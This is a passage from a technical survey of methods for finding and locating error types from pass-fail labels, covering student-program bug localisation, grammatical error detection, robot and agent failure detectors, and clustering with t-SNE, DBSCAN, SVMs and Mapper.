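The bias also depends on how the network is built and trained. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the function each hidden unit applies to its input can shift a network's preference from digits to photographs. But the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph gave the answer to find the right function. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) modified gradient descent so that image networks learned more from the neglected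 photographs. He also tried four ways to make ensemble members learn different things in language models, which are closer to an error classifier for text, but none clearly beat an ordinary ensemble.

A hard feature may be difficult to find by clustering even if the network learns it. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both the easy and the hard rule, the representations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy rule alone. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that features more common in the data dominate representations in the same way, and that pretraining on the hard feature narrows the gap.

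### Rare types and the amount of data

The most substantial revision concerns the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule costs L bits to describe, and each of the N training examples costs a further D bits because the rule predicts its label imperfectly. The theory predicts that the network will use the rule with the lowest total, L + N × D. A complex but accurate rule 2 overtakes a simple rule 1 when

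N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The formula roughly explains why rare error types disappear. Suppose the error classifier already detects wrong units and slips, and a detector for dropped conditions requires another 3,000 bits. Among the 760 remaining answers, 60 fail, and detecting them would save 0.30 bits per answer, averaged over all 1,000. The detector would save as many bits as it requires after about 10,000 answers. If only 6 of the 760 dropped a condition, the saving would be 0.05 bits per answer, and the detector would need about 59,000 answers.

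Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with a colour and a small watermark as well as a shape. They estimated L from how quickly a network learned each feature when the others were scrambled. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape, and in a second setting from shape to the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across different levels of noise and complexity. So an error type missing from a classifier trained on 5,000 answers may appear in one trained on 50,000. However, the theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, while the networks switched gradually and used a mix of old and new features near the switching point.

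Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rare type is missing. When Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Average accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on the worst group was 40.4%.

### Errors that the input doesn't show

More data doesn't help if the input contains no trace of the error. Suppose the error classifier sees the answers but not the problems. An answer that drops a condition may then look exactly like a correct answer to a simpler problem. If all 60 such answers look like the 700 passes, the classifier can do no better than give all 760 a 7.9% probability of failing. Each of the 60 fails then pushes the logit up by 0.921, and each of the 700 passes pushes it down by 0.079. Each total is 55.3, so they cancel and learning stops.

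No later analysis can recover this type, because identical inputs have identical representations in every layer. Information is also lost when a long agent log exceeds the classifier's input limit and the mistake is in the missing part, or when a run fails because a website was down and the log doesn't record it. The remedy is to give the classifier whatever the checker used to reach the verdict, starting with the problem.

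### Shortcuts

Length can be a shortcut because a model may write more when it is struggling. Topic can also be one, since geometry problems may be harder than problems about prices. Whether a property is a shortcut depends on the task. Adding a harmless sentence to a correct answer normally leaves it correct, but if the task sets a word limit, exceeding it is an error.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learns to find the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so almost no training signal is left for learning chess.

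Most shortcuts are less reliable than the arrows, and they affect error types unevenly. Suppose 200 of the 300 failed answers are long, but only 140 of the 700 passes are. At first, the classifier gives every answer a 30% probability of failing, and each failed answer contributes 0.70 to the signal. Once it learns that long answers fail more often, it gives long answers 59% and short ones 15%. A long failed answer now contributes 0.41 and a short one 0.85. Error types that occur mostly in long answers therefore lose much of their signal, while types that occur in short answers gain some.

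More data can make the classifier rely more on topic. If the dataset contains many answers to each problem, the classifier can memorise which problems usually lead to failure. Similarly, the networks in Marty and colleagues' experiment started to use watermarks only when the training set was large enough to make memorising them worthwhile. A larger set of watermarks delayed the switch, which suggests collecting answers to new problems as well as more answers to the old ones.

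### What makes error types recoverable

Even a perfect error classifier would not show which types cause the failures. A quantity is identifiable if different values always lead to different data. Error types are not identifiable from verdicts alone, because any division of the failures fits the OR formula. Someone could define e₁ as "a failed answer about trains" and e₂ as "any other failed answer", and the formula would still give the right verdict on all 1,000 answers. To rule out such divisions, a method needs either assumptions about the error types or more information.

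If each error type is a threshold on a weighted sum of known measurements, the passing answers lie on the correct side of every threshold, in a region called an intersection of half-spaces. A cube is one example, with a half-space for each of its six faces. If the verdict were known at every point, the faces would determine the error types, because a solid region of this kind has only one minimal list of half-spaces. An error that never causes a failure on its own adds no face, so it can't be detected this way, as with slips that always come with a wrong unit. The result also doesn't provide a practical way to find the faces from a limited number of examples, and few real errors are thresholds on measurements that someone has already listed.

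The theorem by Yang and colleagues instead assumes that the inputs already form well-separated clusters. It does not guarantee that those clusters correspond to errors.

Several tests per answer provide more information than a single verdict. Suppose one test detects wrong units and slips, another detects slips and dropped conditions, and a third detects wrong units and dropped conditions. An answer with a single error fails exactly two tests, and that pair identifies the error. An answer with two or three errors fails all three tests, so the results don't show which combination it has. If every test detected all three errors, three results would provide no more information than one.

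Real tests also make mistakes. For one error type, the unknowns are how common it is and, for each test, how often it misses the error and how often it raises a false alarm. Two tests give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, but three tests give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal implies that three tests are enough to determine the unknowns, apart from swapping the names "present" and "absent", if each test's result depends on the error and the tests make their mistakes independently. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* deals with the harder case of several hidden attributes.

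Marking each part of an answer separately is simpler still, but somebody has to decide beforehand which parts to mark. Paired repairs avoid some of that work. A pair consists of a failed answer and a version that passes after a small change, such as a student's last failing program and first passing one. Both versions have the same topic and nearly the same length, so most shortcuts cancel out. The change then points to the error. In the invented example, the 30 answers with two errors would still fail after the unit was corrected, which shows that they contain another error. A pair is most informative when the failed answer has only one error, because a repair that fixes several doesn't show which mattered.

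More detailed labels don't necessarily make the classifier better at predicting verdicts. On four image datasets, Pirovano and colleagues found that training on subclass labels improved accuracy on the two-label task when data was scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. With plenty of data, the main reason to collect such labels is to tell the error types apart.

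## Locating the error inside a failed output

A paired repair shows where an error is because somebody has already fixed it. Most collections of failed outputs contain no repairs, so a method has to locate the error by turning the verdict on the whole output into a score for each line, word or step. It can either train a network to predict the verdict from scores it gives each part, or train an ordinary error classifier and then measure how much its prediction depends on each part.

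### Pooling the parts

Multiple-instance learning can treat an answer as a bag whose parts are its lines. A network computes a logit sᵢ for each line and converts it into pᵢ, the probability that the line contains an error. A pooling function then combines the lines into one prediction. A natural choice follows the OR formula:

P(fail) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the answer passes, the gradient of the loss with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ, so training lowers every line's score. If the answer fails, the gradient is −pᵢ × (1 − P) / P, where P is the predicted probability of a fail. Training then raises every line's score, with the largest increases for lines where pᵢ is already high.

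This difference makes localisation possible. The line "7 × 8 = 56" occurs in many passing answers, each of which lowers its score, while "7 × 8 = 54" occurs almost only in failed ones. Comparing many answers can reveal which line is wrong, even though no single failed answer does. The comparison also picks out shortcuts, so if the judged system tends to write "this is tricky" before it fails, that sentence will get a high score.

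One error can also keep the network from learning to detect another, as in the classifier as a whole. Suppose a failed answer has two wrong lines, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient on each line's score is then 0.17. Once the first line reaches 0.98, the gradient on the second is only 0.005. Under max pooling, which uses only the highest-scoring line, the second line gets no gradient. Average pooling avoids this by giving every line the same gradient, but a single wrong line among 50 then contributes only a fiftieth of its score to the logit.

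### Attention over student programs

Attention is a form of pooling in which the network learns how much each part should count. *Automated Identification of Logical Errors in Programs* (Hoq, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to look for logical errors, which let a program compile but make it give wrong results. The researchers trained the network on 47,764 Java programs that students wrote for 50 introductory problems, the same programs used in the other study from Hoq's group. The network learned only from whether each program was correct, without test results, a rubric or labelled errors.

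A parser turns each program into a syntax tree. An "if" statement, for example, branches into its condition and its body. The method uses every subtree, from a single expression up to the whole program, because errors vary in size and a large one may contain a smaller one. The network computes a vector for each subtree and multiplies it by a learned attention vector to get a score. It converts the scores into weights, combines the weighted subtree vectors into one vector for the program, and predicts the verdict from that vector.

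The original version of the network used softmax weights:

aᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(scoreₙ))

Softmax weights add up to 1, so a high weight on one error leaves little for the others. Hoq and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, aᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−scoreᵢ)), which computes each weight independently. The table compares the two on an invented program with two errors.

| Subtree | Score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid weight |
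|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Wrong return value | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Correct declaration | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Hoq and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2, at which softmax finds one error in this example and the sigmoid finds both. Softmax can never flag more than five subtrees at this threshold, but one student program contained ten errors. The sigmoid can flag too many subtrees, since any score above −1.39 passes, including some negative scores.

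In early experiments the sigmoid did flag too many subtrees, so the researchers added an entropy term to the loss:

H = −λ × (a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

The entropy term was meant to concentrate attention on fewer subtrees, but it pushes weights below about 0.37 towards 0 and weights above that towards 1, because −a log a is zero when a is 0 or 1 and highest when a is about 0.37. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so low entropy does mean few high weights. Sigmoid weights don't have this constraint, so ten subtrees with a weight of 1 incur the same zero penalty as one subtree at 1 and nine at 0. A penalty on the sum of the weights would have favoured fewer subtrees directly.

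The term was also very weak. Hoq and colleagues set λ to 0.000035 so that the term would not make the verdict predictions worse. A program with 100 subtrees could incur a penalty of at most 0.0013, compared with a loss of 0.14 for giving the right verdict a probability of 87%. They don't report results without the term, so its effect on localisation is unclear.

### How well the student-program method works

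The network predicted the verdict with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best of the other models and 0.61 for always answering "incorrect". To test localisation, two experts marked the errors in all 957 incorrect programs for the problem caughtSpeeding and in 200 for each of four other problems. Recall is the share of the marked errors that the method found, and precision is the share of flagged subtrees that contained an error.

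| Problem | Recall, all errors | Recall, strategic errors | Recall, conceptual errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caughtSpeeding | 96% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| redTicket | 90% | 85% | 96% | 88% |
| countCode | 97% | 85% | 96% | 82% |
| sum13 | 83% | 93% | 76% | 90% |
| canBalance | 92% | 98% | 85% | 92% |

Strategic errors are flaws in the algorithm, and conceptual errors are misunderstandings of programming itself. The method also found every error in a third category, syntax mistakes that still compile, such as "&" in place of "&&".

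Hoq and colleagues also applied a stricter test on caughtSpeeding, counting a program as a success only if the method found all its errors. The success rate was 86%, which is hard to reconcile with the 96% recall if both figures cover all 957 programs. The programs averaged 2.6 errors each, or about 2,500 in total, so missing 4% of the errors would affect at most about 100 programs, or 10%. The 86% may cover only programs with several errors, or the 96% may be recall averaged over programs.

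The more serious problem is that a large subtree is likely to contain an error just because it is large. The largest subtree is the whole program, which contains every error. Suppose a program has 12 statements, three of which are wrong. A statement chosen at random is wrong 25% of the time, but if the errors fall at random, a block of six statements contains at least one 91% of the time, which is about the precision in the table. Hoq and colleagues report neither the size of the flagged subtrees nor a comparison with random subtrees of the same size. Their simple baseline always predicts the average number of errors, so it tests counting, not localisation. The high precision may well reflect real localisation, but a method that flagged half of every program could achieve similar precision.

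They did compare localisation with code2vec, an older network that applies attention to paths through the syntax tree. Other researchers have clustered its vectors to find misconceptions. On caughtSpeeding, code2vec reached 43% recall and 37% precision, against 97% and 85% for the new method. But both sets of results were judged by the language model GPT-4o-mini instead of the experts. Its figures for the new method were fairly close to the experts' 96% and 90%, but nobody checked its judgments of code2vec. A path also covers much less code than a large subtree, so the comparison partly favours the new method for selecting more code.

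Attention weights also carry no sign, so a subtree with a high weight may be pushing the prediction towards a pass. If a linear layer follows, the subtree's contribution to the logit for failure is its attention weight times w · v, where v is the subtree's vector and w holds the layer's weights. With an attention weight of 0.9, the contribution is +2.7 if w · v is 3 and −1.8 if it is −2, and only the first is evidence of an error. This may explain some of the false alarms, since Hoq and colleagues noticed that several flagged subtrees were constructs that a correct solution needs.

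### From sentences to words

Finding grammatical errors is a stricter test, because a single marked word is unlikely to contain an error by chance. A network learns from sentences labelled only as correct or incorrect, then must mark the wrong words. In 2018, Rei and Søgaard used attention for this and added two conditions to the loss. The highest word score must match the sentence's label, and the lowest must indicate a correct word even when the sentence is incorrect. The second condition penalises marking every word, which the entropy term in the student-program method does not do. Schmaltz later adapted both conditions in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*.

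Schmaltz's own network uses max pooling. It starts from BERT, a pretrained language model that provides a vector for each word in its context. A thousand filters each compute one number per word, and only each filter's highest value passes to the final linear layer, which multiplies it by a weight. Each of these values comes from a particular word, so the logit can be divided among the words. In the sentence "He go home", for example, one filter might peak at "go" with a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5, another at "go" with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1, and a third at "home" with a value of 1 and a weight of −0.5. Then "go" scores 3.5, "home" scores −0.5 and "He" scores 0, before adding a constant.

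The test used sentences written by learners of English, in which about 15% of the words were wrong. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

| Method | Labels in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word | None | 15.2 | 100 | 26.4 |
| Rei and Søgaard's attention | Sentences | 28.0 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| Schmaltz's method without BERT | Sentences | 20.4 | 50.8 | 29.1 |
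| Schmaltz's method with BERT | Sentences | 47.7 | 36.7 | 41.5 |
| Older network without BERT | Words | 49.2 | 27.0 | 34.8 |

The older methods did barely better than marking every word as an error, and most of the later gain came with BERT's pretrained vectors. A network that used these vectors and was trained only on sentence labels outperformed an older network trained on word labels. Word labels still helped when both networks used BERT. On a measure that favours precision, the network trained on word labels scored 58.7 and the one trained on sentence labels scored 45.0.

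These experiments also show that a network can judge sentences accurately and still locate errors poorly. Schmaltz trained two networks on BERT's vectors, with F1 scores of 86.4 and 86.3 for classifying sentences, but their precision on words was 26.8 and 47.7. The less precise network used filters that span three to five words and credited every word in the span. Rei and Søgaard's network had a sentence score of 85.1 whether they located errors by attention or by gradients, but the gradients gave a word-level F1 of only 21.7, which is worse than marking every word as an error.

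### Attribution against a reference program

Attribution divides a trained network's prediction among its inputs. The simplest method takes the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each input, but this fails when the network is confident. In the two-unit network with logit 4hA + 4hB − 2, an answer with both a wrong unit and a slip has a 99.8% predicted probability of failing. Each gradient is only 0.01, so both errors seem unimportant.

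Integrated gradients solve this by comparing the input x with a reference input x′ and averaging the gradient along the straight line between them:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the predicted probability, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the reference is an answer with no error, the probability rises from 0.119 to 0.998, and each error's attribution is 0.439, half of the difference.

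Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2019), in *Deep Learning for Bug-Localization in Student Programs*, applied this to C programs from 29 programming tasks. Their network predicts whether a program passes a particular test without running it, so it learned from one label per test rather than a single verdict. As the reference, they used another student's correct program, choosing the one with the closest representation. An input of zeros, the equivalent of the black picture often used for images, did not work for programs. Where the two programs have the same code in the same position, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the code receives no attribution. They averaged the remaining attributions within each line and ranked the lines.

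Gupta and colleagues located the bugs by comparing each buggy program with a correct version by the same student that differed in fewer than five lines. This gave them 2,136 programs. The network was 96% accurate on ordinary validation data but predicted only 54% of the failures in this set. The researchers attribute the gap to the different make-up of the two sets. One would also expect this gap if the network relied on broad differences between good and bad programs, since a program that needs one small repair to pass looks much like a correct one.

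They attempted localisation only where the network had predicted the failure, which left 1,449 programs. A buggy line ranked first in 20% of them, in the top five in 57% and in the top ten in 80%. The programs averaged about 25 lines, and in a 25-line program with one buggy line, ten lines chosen at random would include it 40% of the time. If programs whose failure the network did not predict are counted as misses, the share with a buggy line ranked first falls from 20% to 14%.

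Running the programs worked better for finding the single most likely line. Ochiai, an established method, records which lines each test executes and ranks highest those that failing tests execute and passing tests don't. With one failing test and all the passing ones, it ranked a buggy line first in 27% of the programs. With only one passing test, that fell to 16%. So a learned method is most useful when there are few tests or when nobody can run the output, as with an essay or a mathematical argument.

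### Giving every step the final verdict

Many failure detectors for robots and software agents copy a run's pass-fail label to each of its steps instead of pooling. SAFE, a detector for robots that follow language instructions, does this. It reads the internal representation of the robot's control model at each step, and in a failed run it treats every step as a failure, even those before anything went wrong.

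With enough data, a detector trained like this estimates the probability that the run will fail, given everything up to the current step. The same applies to a verifier for mathematical reasoning that learns only from final answers and then scores partial solutions. The change in the estimate from one step to the next can serve as a score for that step. Suppose the estimated probability of failure on a word problem starts at 30%, falls to 25% after the first line, jumps to 90% after "7 × 8 = 54" and ends at 92%. The changes are −5, +65 and +2 points, so the second line stands out. As with integrated gradients, the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial estimates.

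However, a step that makes failure more likely is not necessarily wrong. A correct but clumsy approach can raise the estimated chance of failure because it often leads to mistakes later. A real error may barely change the estimate if the judged system usually corrects itself. The estimate may also jump when the output reveals that the problem is hard. Among the labels Subhnil and colleagues used, only the position of the step that caused the failure shows where the error is.

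In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) measured how much labelled failure times help in detecting robot failures. They watched 500 runs of each of three control models frame by frame and noted when the robot first clearly departed from its task. They then trained detectors on three tasks and tested how well they could tell normal steps from failing ones on seven others. The table lists the AUC for single steps, where 0.5 is chance. An MLP reads one step at a time, while an LSTM also keeps a memory of earlier steps.

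| Detector | Labels | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | Whole runs | 0.766 | 0.819 | 0.647 |
| SAFE, LSTM | Whole runs | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.677 |
| Plain MLP | A few failure times | 0.618 | 0.786 | 0.380 |
| Plain LSTM | A few failure times | 0.707 | 0.731 | 0.450 |
| FailureSpot, MLP | A few failure times and movement signals | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |
| FailureSpot, LSTM | A few failure times and movement signals | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.665 |

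The plain detectors learned from fewer than 25 runs with exact failure times. For each control model, the better version of SAFE beat both of them, so a large number of imprecise labels was more useful than a few exact ones. FailureSpot had the same number of exact labels but first trained on signs of trouble in the robot's planned movements, such as standing still or abruptly changing plans. It then requested failure times for the runs it was least certain about. This made it clearly better for π0 and somewhat better for π0-FAST, but not for OpenVLA. The movement signals also build in a guess about what failures look like, which a researcher looking for unknown error types may not want.

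A second robot study, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of labelling a failed run. On its largest benchmark, the method that gave the best early warnings labelled every step before the failure as failing and left out all later steps. Ma and colleagues regard these early steps as wrongly labelled, but they are trying to locate the mistake, whereas Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues are trying to warn of it in advance. A detector that responds to difficult tasks could give excellent warnings and still point to the wrong moment.

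FailureSpot's advantage also did not hold when Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from the description in the paper. The test measured how many failures it flagged by the time they occurred, at false alarm rates of up to 40%. On unseen tasks, it did worse than the LSTM version of SAFE in four of five settings. When the new tasks required a skill absent from training, it scored 19.6 out of 100 and SAFE scored 30.1. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, and the failure times came from a language model given the videos.

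### Learning only from success

A method can also train only on successes. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on about 80 successful runs of a tool-using agent. They represent each step by the average of a language model's internal vectors, reduced to 64 numbers. The network learns to reconstruct how these numbers change over a successful run. In a failed run, each step's score is the squared distance between its actual and reconstructed representations. The method flags a step if its score is higher than those of 80% of the steps in held-out successful runs.

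On 88 failed runs with hand-marked errors, the new method reached an F1 of 0.435. Two standard anomaly detectors reached 0.411, flagging one random step per run gave 0.255, and GPT-5, a language model from 2025, reached 0.181 when asked to list the faulty steps. The gap to the random baseline would shrink if both methods flagged three steps per run. The random baseline found 25% of the errors with one step per run, which implies that the runs had around four steps. Three random steps per run would therefore have a precision of about 0.28 and a recall of roughly 0.7, for an F1 of about 0.40. A version of the new method that always flags three steps reached 0.420.

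The precision of the version with a threshold is better evidence. It was 0.443, compared with 0.284 for a random step. Across all thresholds, the AUC was 0.629, so the scores contain a little information about where the errors are. On a second benchmark, with different tasks and a different agent, the AUC was 0.758, but only 18% of the flagged steps were the marked error. Because the faulty step in benchmarks like these can partly be guessed from its position, such scores also need to be compared with a guess based on position.

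Training on successes avoids the need for labelled failures, but it detects unusual steps, which are not always wrong. If an agent finds an inventive way around a broken website, that step may get a high anomaly score even though it is good. A mistake that also occurs in many successful runs will look normal. Yeh and colleagues saw a related problem in individual cases, where the method missed the original mistake but flagged the later step where the agent described the failure.

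### A place is not yet a type

A method that located every error in the 300 failed answers of the invented example would produce a list of marked lines, but the list wouldn't show that 150 of the answers share a unit error. A single line can also contain two types of error, as "7 × 8 = 54 km" would if it had both an arithmetic slip and a wrong unit. Hoq and colleagues had experts sort the errors by hand into strategic, conceptual and syntactic ones, and their network did not produce these categories.

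Some errors, such as a dropped condition, have no location because they consist of a missing line. When a repair inserted a new line, Gupta and colleagues marked the line before it as buggy, purely as a scoring convention. Hoq and colleagues found that their method highlighted structures related to the missing code in a few incomplete programs, but these programs made up less than 1% of the submissions they evaluated.

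Localisation still makes grouping easier, because it removes most of the text about the topic. The fragments "54 km" and "12 kg" both contain a number and a unit, even if one answer is about a train and the other about a recipe. But the fragment alone may not be enough, since "km" is wrong only if the problem asks for metres. It is therefore better to use the representation that the network computed for the marked part while reading the whole input. Schmaltz did this with the filter values for each word, and searched the training data for the word with the most similar values. When the distance between the values was small, the matches tended to be similar features in similar contexts.

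## Grouping failures by clusters and directions

Once each failed output, or the part that made it fail, has a representation, a researcher can look for failures with something in common by clustering them. The alternative is to find a direction in the representation and score each failure by how far it lies along that direction. Both approaches are difficult because the largest differences between failed outputs usually come from topic, length or style.

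### Clustering student programs

Shi and colleagues used pass-fail labels to identify and name errors in 207 student programs from an introductory computing course. The students had to draw a square spiral in Snap, a block-based programming language. Graders had marked each program as pass or fail on six rubric items, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all six, which 38% did.

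They trained code2vec, the network that applies attention to paths through the syntax tree, to predict this single verdict. On held-out programs it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for always predicting a fail. Its AUC was 0.814, while the best simpler model, which used weighted word counts, reached 0.689. The rest of the method had four steps:

1. Choose one trained network at random and take the vectors that enter its attention layer.
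2. Reduce these vectors to a low-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
3. Take the programs that failed one rubric item and cluster them with DBSCAN. Repeat this for the other five items.
4. Keep up to four of the densest clusters for each item, and have an instructor read the programs in them.

DBSCAN takes two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within ε of them. Everything else is noise. Shi and colleagues set ε to 11 and the minimum to 3. Suppose six programs lie along a line at 0, 8, 15, 40, 47 and 90. The program at 8 has three programs within 11, counting itself, so the first three form a cluster. The programs at 40 and 47 are within 11 only of each other,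 so they are noise, as is the one at 90. With ε at 25, the first five would all form one cluster.

The procedure produced 17 clusters. The instructor, who was also one of the researchers, found a shared misconception in 13 of them and described seven distinct misconceptions. Two other researchers then checked every program against the descriptions.

| Misconception | Clusters | Programs in each cluster | Programs that didn't match |
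|---|---|---|---|
| Many copied "move" and "turn" blocks instead of a loop | 4 | 11, 10, 9, 6 | 2 |
| The same, with a medium number of blocks | 3 | 5, 4, 4 | 2 |
| Shape of a fixed size | 2 | 7, 4 | 1 |
| Loop repeats sides, not rotations | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Number of rotations not taken from the parameter | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Custom block not tested | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Variable not initialised | 1 | 3 | 1 |
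| No consistent pattern | 4 | 11, 5, 4, 4 | – |

The clusters were useful because students can fail the same rubric item for different reasons. Among the students who failed the item "procedure with one parameter", some had copied blocks instead of using a loop, some had used a loop with a fixed number of repeats, and three had put the number of rotations in an ordinary variable. A student who can't yet write a loop needs different help from one who doesn't understand parameters.

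### How strong the student-program evidence is

Shi and colleagues clustered each rubric item separately, so their result depends on more than the overall verdict. Narrowing the search to one item removes many irrelevant differences before clustering. They don't report results from running DBSCAN on all the failed programs together, so the study doesn't show what can be found from the overall verdict alone.

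Separate clustering also repeats the same misconception across clusters, since a student who fails one item often fails others. Seven of the 13 named clusters involve copied "move" and "turn" blocks. The 17 clusters have 99 places but contain only 63 different programs. In 69 of those places, the program has the misconception its cluster is named after.

"Discovering Error Types from Pass-Fail Labels" also reports that the clusters were compact. The average distance between programs in a cluster was 0.04 to 0.25 times the average distance from a program to the overall centre. But the researchers had selected the densest clusters, so low values would be expected even if the clusters meant nothing.

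They compared these figures with tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one syntax tree into another. The clusters were always less compact by that measure, and they concluded that traditional code clustering would not easily have found them. But on this scale two randomly chosen programs average at least 1, because the average distance to the centre can't exceed the average distance between two points. Thirteen of the 17 clusters scored below 1, so their programs had more similar code than random pairs, and traditional clustering might have found some of them.

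The exceptions are the four clusters with many copied blocks, which scored about 2. Their programs share a habit but differ greatly in length, so these clusters are the best evidence that the representation captures more than similar code. But programs built from the same two blocks contain similar paths, so code2vec might have grouped them without training on verdicts. The study could have tested this by clustering the vectors of an untrained code2vec, but it did not include that control. It also used only one of the 50 trained networks, although Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments with images showed that repeating the training can produce different clusters.

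### What t-SNE does to distances

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would choose j as its neighbour is

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d_ik² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i. The user sets a rough number of neighbours, called the perplexity, and the algorithm chooses each σᵢ to match it. The algorithm then arranges the points on a map so that the neighbour probabilities there resemble the original ones.

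In t-SNE, adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so the map stays the same even though the data may look very different. Suppose points are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart across groups. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10 and about 10.4, so the groups are barely separated, but t-SNE can still draw them as two separate clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with almost no separation.

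Both datasets in the example have the same nearest neighbours in the same order, so the map may still put the right points together. But a reader can't trust the gaps between groups, and DBSCAN with a fixed radius depends on them. DBSCAN's noise label is also doubtful after t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. In another experiment, adding a single point at the centre of high-dimensional data destroyed two clear clusters.

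t-SNE can also miss groups that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents several such cases, and changing the settings or the optimisation algorithm didn't solve the problem. On the other side, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, prove that the method recovers clusters that are well separated to begin with. A researcher looking for unknown error types has no assurance that they are. It is safer to run the clustering on the representation itself and use t-SNE only to draw the result.

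### A direction from right to wrong

Jain and colleagues don't compare failures with one another. Their linear classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between the images that a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Let xᵢ be the representation of an image, and let cᵢ be +1 if the model was right and −1 if it was wrong. The SVM chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

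The decision value h(x) = w · x + b is positive on the "right" side of the boundary and negative on the "wrong" side, and its size is proportional to the distance from the boundary. The margin is the strip between h = −1 and h = 1, which has width 2/‖w‖. The first term therefore favours a wide strip, the second penalises points that are inside it or misclassified, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

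The representation comes from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space. Jain and colleagues did not use the representation of the model under study because that model may have memorised its training images. If so, it could represent the few older women in the training data quite differently from older women in new images. An error classifier could memorise failed answers in the same way, which is a reason to look for groups among outputs it was not trained on.

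The SVM's accuracy on held-out images measures how consistent the mistakes are. This accuracy rose when the researchers planted a stronger link between age and gender in the face data. They also applied the method to chest X-rays without a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), where nobody had labelled difficult groups beforehand. An X-ray position used for patients too ill to stand accounted for 38% of the images, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. However, the SVM flagged 28% of all images, while the model was wrong on 13%, so the model got more than half of the flagged images right.

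The two-unit network from earlier shows how one direction can merge two error types. Its hidden layer puts passes at (0, 0), answers with wrong units at (1, 0), slips at (0, 1) and answers with both errors at (1, 1). If λ is large, the SVM gives w = (−2, −2) and b = 1. A pass then has a decision value of 1, an answer with one error has −1, and an answer with both has −3. Someone who reads the most extreme failures first will see the 30 answers with both errors and may take the two errors for one type. The other 210 failures are tied, whether the error is a wrong unit or a slip.

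The difference between a wrong unit and a slip is perpendicular to w, so clustering the failures after removing that direction could still separate these two error types. If two error types lie on opposite sides of the passes, as with answers that are too high or too low, the SVM may detect only the more common type.

Having only one direction is an advantage when there is one dominant failure. On the face data, Domino, an earlier method that fits several overlapping clusters in CLIP's representation, singled out the older women and younger men less consistently than the SVM did.

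### Clusters sorted by error

*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) groups failures with Mapper, an algorithm that turns a dataset into a graph. Mapper sorts the data into overlapping bins according to chosen quantities, clusters the points in each bin and links clusters that share points. One of the quantities is the prediction error, so the model's error is about the same on all the inputs in a cluster.

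They tested this on a network that recognised 99.05% of clean handwritten digits. Randomly flipping pixels cut its accuracy to 40%. They clustered the clean and noisy digits by the network's internal representations, and sorted them by attributes including the true digit and the probabilities the network gave to its own answer and to the true one. They kept groups with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%.

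This left 39 groups. Five more runs, each on a different 80% of the images, produced 41 groups four times and 37 once. The groups could still have had different members from run to run, and Carlsson and colleagues don't report whether they did.

The 39 groups also probably don't represent 39 error types. Sorting by the true digit keeps different digits in separate groups, so there are about four groups per digit. All the failures had the same cause, random noise. The researchers examined three groups of fives. In all three, the network tended to predict an 8, often because the noise had closed the loops of the 5. It still gave the correct digit a fair probability in one group, but very little in the other two. A person would probably describe all three groups as noisy 5s mistaken for 8s. Because Mapper sorted by the probability of the true digit, it may have split one type of mistake by how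 confident the network was.

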